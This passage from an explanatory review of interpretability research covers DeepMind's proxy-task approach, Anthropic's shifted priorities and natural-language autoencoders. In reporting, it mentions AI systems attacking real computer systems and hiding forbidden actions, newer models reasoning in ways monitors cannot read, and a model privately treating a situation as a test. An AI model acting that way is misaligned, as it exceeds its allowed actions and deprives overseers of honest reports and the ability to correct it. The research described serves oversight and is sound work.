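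*The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects to judging interpretability by a chosen metric. The older programme expected that understanding networks would slowly bring benefits nobody could specify in advance, and a proxy task can reward only benefits that someone has already specified. DeepMind answers that without feedback from proxy tasks, researchers can easily mistake interesting results for progress. The team cites its own 2024 work on sparse autoencoders, in which it spent months improving reconstruction scores without learning whether the features would be useful.

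Anthropic, long the most prominent laboratory pursuing full reverse engineering, has also changed course, more out of urgency than disappointment. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote on 3 December 2026 that the team now concentrates on work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on new ways of describing model cognition at different levels of abstraction. AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what led to this. Newer models also do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Reading what a model writes, the simplest method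 DeepMind recommends, is therefore less effective, and methods that inspect activations are more valuable.

Those methods need not involve circuits. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model treated a situation as a test without saying so. Such a description can show what information is present at one point in the network, but not which heads moved it there or whether the answer depends on it. The training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly reward faithful descriptions, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods.
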